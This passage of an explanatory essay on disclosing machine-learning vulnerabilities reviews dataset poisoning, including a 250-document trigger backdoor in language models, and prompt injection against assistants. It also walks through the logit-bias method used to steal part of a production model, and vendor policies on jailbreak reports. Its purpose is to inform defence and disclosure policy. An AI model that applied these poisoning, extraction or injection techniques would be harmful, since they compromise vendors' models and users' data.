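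The hashes completely stop an attacker from swapping pictures after the maintainer has recorded them, but they also reject pictures with harmless changes such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues found that about 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose 1.8 million pictures, or 62 percent of those still online. Adoption was also uneven. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

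This flaw had identifiable owners and a working fix because it lay in how people distribute data, not in a trained model. Hashes can't help if the material was already harmful when the maintainer first collected it, and nobody has a trusted original for the whole web.

An attacker may need very little such material. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training text included documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

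Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changes as models grow, adding more clean text does little to mitigate the attack. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. In those tests, the trigger made models comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

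The danger to products in use is less certain. Anthropic describes the attacks as simple ones designed to trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the effect of poisoned pretraining data survives realistic pre-release safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack. Such training could become a partial repair that doesn't require anyone to find the poisoned documents, though how quickly the effect faded varied with how the poison had been mixed in.

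### Defences since the brief

Image classifiers have become more robust since 2019, largely because researchers have applied adversarial training to bigger models and more data. As of 2025, even the most robust ones still misclassify many altered images that they classify correctly when unaltered. The figure for lost accuracy in the brief's example is out of date, but developers still have to trade some accuracy for robustness.

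Vendors can often close a particular route for prompt injection, as Microsoft did with its Copilot flaw, but the underlying weakness in the language model remains. Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions, and they filter incoming text for signs of an attack. Both measures have the same problem as preprocessing, since an attacker who knows about them can search for wording that gets through.

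Limiting what the model is allowed to do is more dependable. An assistant with no means of sending email can't leak a document by email, even if an attacker's text has taken control of it, but it is also less useful to someone who wants help with their email. Lohn and Hoffman had this kind of mitigation in mind, and they expected patches to cause a similar loss of usefulness.

### Weighing the choices

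To weigh these trade-offs, users and their security teams need the better risk assessment that Lohn and Hoffman recommend. This requires understanding the vulnerabilities, who might exploit them, and how much harm would follow. Accepting the risk can be reasonable. According to Spring and colleagues, owners can decide whether a system is valuable enough to justify its risk, and some may find they have taken on more vulnerable systems than they realised.

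The brief has no worked example, but the figures from Xie and colleagues can supply one. Suppose a company has to choose between the normally trained and the adversarially trained versions of the denoising network. An attacker alters a share q of the pictures, and the normal version misreads all of those. The two versions then read the following percentages of pictures correctly:

- normal training: 79.08 × (1 − q)
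- adversarial training: 65.30 × (1 − q) + 42.6 × q

The defended and undefended models make equally many mistakes when attackers alter about 24% of all the pictures (q ≈ 0.24). Below that share, the undefended model makes fewer mistakes overall.

Mistakes don't all do the same harm, though. Suppose attackers alter 100 of 10,000 pictures. Adversarial training would prevent about 43 misreadings of altered pictures and add about 1,364 misreadings of ordinary ones. It would be worth using only if a mistake caused by an attacker did at least 32 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. A company that sorts holiday photographs would probably keep the more accurate model and accept the risk. A company that screens luggage for weapons might decide differently, but it would also have to count the weapons that the more robust model missed in unaltered pictures.

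## Deciding whether to disclose and whom to inform

A company can weigh the risk of keeping a vulnerable model only if it knows about the vulnerability. If no patch is coming, the finder has to decide whether to tell anyone besides the vendor. Lohn and Hoffman want disclosure guidance to focus less on informing vendors and more on informing users.

### The case for keeping a flaw secret

If a finder publishes a flaw that nobody can patch, attackers learn about it and the systems stay vulnerable. According to Lohn and Hoffman, some flaws now stay secret because a patch is impossible, because few users would receive it, or because the software already has other known, unpatched flaws. Flaws in many ML systems would qualify for secrecy on these grounds.

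Governments also have a reason to keep flaws secret, because their intelligence agencies can use them to gather information. The US government published its process for deciding whether to disclose flaws in November 2017, and the British government followed a year later. In Britain, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ makes the decision with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of it. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* quotes Ian Levy, then the centre's technical director, as saying that the default is to tell the vendor and have it fix the flaw. According to *The Equities Process*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, GCHQ decides by asking whether secrecy has a clear and overriding benefit for national security. The Commissioner has overseen these decisions under statutory powers since 8 December 2022.

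Lohn and Hoffman report that the British government doesn't disclose flaws in unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design" software because it sees "no security benefit in fixing a single vulnerability in inherently vulnerable software". If an abandoned program had 100 known holes and GCHQ found another, fixing the new one would still leave attackers with 100 ways in.

Lohn and Hoffman fear that similar reasoning about ML would leave users of many more systems unaware of the risks. They also object that the US policy, like CERT/CC's guide, relies on vendors to patch flaws, with mitigations as a fallback.

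"Securing AI" argues that users can protect themselves without a patch. A hospital that takes the abandoned program off its network blocks remote attacks through all 101 holes. But to do that, the hospital needs to know only that the program is unsafe, not the details of the latest hole. Security specialists already know that attackers can fool image classifiers, so they learn little from one more example unless it changes what they should do, as it might by showing that a printed picture works as well as an altered file.

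Governments sometimes consider mitigations when deciding whether to disclose a flaw. IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* lists possible routes to mitigation first among the British criteria, and reports that officials review each decision within twelve months. CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency, asks whether mitigations would reduce a flaw's impact on government systems, critical infrastructure and widely used technology. An available mitigation could favour disclosure, because users can act on the warning, or secrecy, because withholding the flaw is less dangerous if users already have the mitigation in place.

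Lohn and Hoffman compare ML users to the hospitals exposed to WannaCry, but they don't mention that Microsoft tells customers when it stops supporting a version of Windows. A hospital can therefore know that it is accepting a risk, while the buyer of a new ML product may get no such notice.

WannaCry also shows that a government's secrets can leak. The attackers used EternalBlue, an exploit that, according to SecurityWeek, came from the US National Security Agency and became public when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it. Ed Williams of the security company Trustwave told SecurityWeek that WannaCry spread two months after the original patch came out. Many organisations had therefore had time to install the patch but hadn't, which counts against a proposal that relies on users to act on warnings.

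### What a warning could achieve

Experts at a 2022 workshop held by CSET and Stanford disagreed about whether to keep flaws without patches secret, according to the workshop's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), by Micah Musser, Lohn and 15 others. One participant suggested that such flaws might call for more secrecy, because publishing them makes attacks more likely. Another wanted users to hear about them in time to apply mitigations. On that view, the usual period of secrecy, which is meant to encourage the vendor to make a patch, loses much of its purpose. The participants reached no consensus on whether or how to change the basic disclosure process.

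A simple calculation shows what separates the two positions. Let r be the chance that attackers find the flaw without help, m the share of users who act on a warning, and e the share of the harm that their mitigation prevents. Assume that attackers always learn of the flaw from a public warning. As a fraction of the worst case, the expected harm is then:

- without a warning: r
- with a warning: 1 − me

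The warning reduces harm only if the share of users who act on it, multiplied by the share of harm the mitigation prevents, is greater than the chance that attackers would not have found the flaw anyway. If attackers have a 70 percent chance of finding it and the mitigation prevents half the harm, more than 60 percent of users would have to act. If attackers have a 95 percent chance, just over 10 percent would be enough. The case for warning users is therefore much stronger for attacks that are already widely known or easy to rediscover.

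A warning can also leave out the attack method. In Lohn and Hoffman's example, phone owners decide whether to turn off face unlocking, when to retrain it, and which data is too sensitive to keep on the phone. They don't need attack code to make these decisions. A company's security team might need more detail, because it may have to test its own systems and choose between filters and extra sensors.

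Lohn and Hoffman don't explain how someone who finds a vulnerability would reach the affected users. A vendor may have a list of its customers, but an outside researcher usually doesn't. Unless the vendor or a coordinator such as CERT/CC passes on a private warning, the researcher can reach all the users only by telling the public, including attackers.

### When the vendor runs the model

Users of a hosted model can't inspect or retrain it, but the vendor can change the service for every customer at once, which is a strong reason to keep reporting flaws in hosted models to vendors first. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, note that most consumer models are hosted, and that nobody can reproduce a flaw in one after the vendor has fixed it.

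*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes a flaw of this kind. At its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W to produce a list of scores, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Because h is much smaller than the number of tokens, these lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways. An attacker who collects more than h of them can work out h, which indicates the model's size, and can recover W except for an unknown transformation of its columns.

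OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to choose each token, for only the top five tokens. It also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of four tokens at a time and compared each with the token that would otherwise have come first. By repeating this, they rebuilt the whole list of scores. Recovering the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, cost them $4 and $12. Finding h for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800.

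*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a blog post by the same researchers, gives the timetable:

- 2020: they discovered the method but saw no interesting use for it.
- October 2023: they realised that it would work on commercial language models.
- November 2023: they built a proof of concept.
- December 2023: they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked there.
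- March 2024: Google had changed its service after the standard 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March, and the researchers then published.

OpenAI had given the researchers permission to attack its models. It later confirmed their results and asked them not to publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models. They agreed and deleted the data from the attack.

Google and OpenAI both restricted queries that combined logit bias with log-probabilities, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that having both features made the attack ten times cheaper. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack, but customers had legitimate uses for it.

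The vendors did roughly what Lohn and Hoffman recommend, but through the ordinary process of a private report, a deadline and coordinated publication. The 90 days were useful even without a complete fix, because the vendors needed time to put the mitigation in place. So the lack of a patch isn't enough reason to skip the waiting period.

However, this case is a weak test of whether to warn users, because the secret at risk belonged to the vendors. The Copilot flaw instead put customers' own data at risk. A warning without attack code might have let cautious customers limit what the assistant could read until Microsoft fixed the flaw, but it might also have prompted attackers to look for the flaw.

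Keeping the model-stealing flaw secret indefinitely would probably have failed, because another group discovered it at about the same time, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. That is a reason to set r high in the calculation above.

### When users run the model themselves

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer can release a better version but can't change the copies people already have. The people running those copies can retrain them, filter their inputs or take them offline. Lohn and Hoffman's advice to inform users fits this case well, because the developer can't take these steps for them.

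The advice also suits companies that further train a vendor's model on their own data, since a fix to the original may not protect their versions. CSET's workshop report notes that different organisations may own the original model, the adapted version and the training algorithm, so a finder may not know which to treat as the vendor.

Public notice is harder to avoid here, since nobody has a complete list of who has downloaded a model. The finder could still tell the developer first, so that a better version, or at least advice on mitigation, is ready when the warning comes out.

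### Which reports vendors accept

Many AI vendors have no public way to receive a report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) surveyed 264 AI vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research company. They looked for disclosure policies on the vendors' websites, on platforms that run bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and through search engines. They found no reporting channel for 96 of the vendors.

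Only 8 percent of companies that provide models had no channel for receiving reports, compared with 68 percent of vendors of data science and machine learning platforms. Customers use these platforms to build and adapt models, so they are among the users Lohn and Hoffman most want to inform. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these products harder to reach than a public chatbot. As Cattell and colleagues note, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure, so those it covers will need a way to receive reports.

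Piao and colleagues also counted how often policies accepted or excluded particular kinds of AI flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (stealing a model through queries) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |

These numbers are small, and only five policies took a position on adversarial examples, but vendors don't seem to exclude flaws just because no complete fix exists, since adversarial examples and most forms of data poisoning also lack one. Jailbreaks differ partly in whom they affect. Google said it rejected them because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

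Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI flaws, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five excluded flaws that researchers couldn't reproduce consistently, and two excluded flaws that they couldn't patch. OpenAI, one of those two, said that model safety problems are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

Lohn and Hoffman worry that flaws without patches go unreported, and these exclusions show how that can happen, though at only a few vendors. The reproducibility rule may matter more, because an attack that works once in a hundred attempts can be dangerous and still fail to meet it. But an exclusion doesn't always prevent a report. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, offered a separate, unpaid channel for AI problems. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention AI. The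 96 vendors with no channel are a larger obstacle, because a finder may have no obvious way to tell them about any flaw.

A researcher who tricks a product built on another company's model, such as a shop's chatbot, may not know which company supplied the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that the product's vendor either forward reports of such attacks to the model's provider or state which provider it uses. They studied how vendors receive reports, but didn't measure how often vendors then warn their own customers.

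### Later proposals

CSET's workshop report recommends that people generally be told when someone uses an AI model on them in a high-risk setting, such as a decision about credit or housing. Many participants also wanted developers to disclose important trade-offs, such as choosing performance over security. But many stressed that the public shouldn't be told about every vulnerability.

The workshop report also recommends that organisations deploying AI share information about attacks through trusted channels. A bank that runs its own fraud detector might therefore receive a detailed warning, while its customers might learn only that the bank uses a fraud detector. This fits the calculation above fairly well, since a small group of security teams is more likely than the general public to act on a warning and less likely to leak it.

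Cattell and colleagues propose a process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. A finder sends the vendor sample inputs and outputs that conflict with the model's stated purpose or limits. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data from the vendor. The process covers biased or harmful behaviour as well as security flaws, so a vendor couldn't dismiss a report just because it fell outside the usual definition of a vulnerability.

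Users wouldn't receive these reports directly, but they would learn about some flaws from an expanded model card, a document describing what a model is for and where it fails. The card would list known problems that the vendor can't or doesn't intend to fix within a year. In one of the paper's examples, the card for an image model discloses that the model is vulnerable to certain adversarial examples and advises against using it for sensitive applications. This is close to the notice Lohn and Hoffman want users of inherently vulnerable systems to have, and it lets buyers know which uses to avoid without providing an attack.

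Listing a flaw on the card would also put it outside the scope of future reports. Vendors could use this to avoid dealing with embarrassing problems, although they would have to admit the problems publicly. Someone who finds a way to carry out a listed attack with far fewer resources might struggle to get the vendor to accept a report, even if users need to know that the risk has grown.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to find the right recipients. The researchers compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had 7 to 53 fields, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A finder who wanted to warn several companies usually had to fill in a separate form for each.

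With their tool, also called FLARE-AI, a finder completes one form with as few as six required fields and can send the report to any of dozens of AI developers, security agencies, flaw databases and coordinators. Several vendors could then start work on the same flaw at once, which could indirectly help users of hosted models. Users can submit reports but aren't among the listed recipients, so someone running a downloaded model would still depend on a developer or coordinator for a warning, or would have to find the flaw in a public database.
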